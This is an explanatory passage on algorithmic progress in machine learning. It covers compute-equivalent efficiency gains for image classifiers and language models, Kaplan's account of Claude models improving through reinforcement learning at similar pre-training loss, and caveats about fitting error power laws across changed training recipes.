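The gains continue from year to year. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better methods on ImageNet were equivalent to ten times as much computing power. At that pace, and with no increase in computation, the 567-fold gain for a 5% error would take about eight years. Estimated gains are faster for language models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the training computation needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, the 567-fold gain would take three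 and a half years. There is no particular reason to expect image classifiers to have improved that quickly, and the leaderboard suggests that they haven't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, draws the same lesson from the company's own models, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

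Kaplan also gives an example of progress that a loss curve does not capture. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but such forecasts do not include gains from later training.

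A team collecting images often changes its training recipe while the data is coming in. Lucas and colleagues kept the network and the training procedure the same through all of their simulated rounds, but they note that real designers may update the model between rounds. Errors measured with different recipes don't belong on one curve. For example, a power law through Zhouluo's 36.0% error at 5,000 images and Zheng and colleagues' 4.8% at 50,000 has an exponent of 0.88 and forecasts that about 110,000 images will halve the error to 2.4%. A power law through Zheng and colleagues' own errors at the two sizes forecasts about 147,000. Retraining on the old subsets with the new recipe takes some computing time but requires no new labels.
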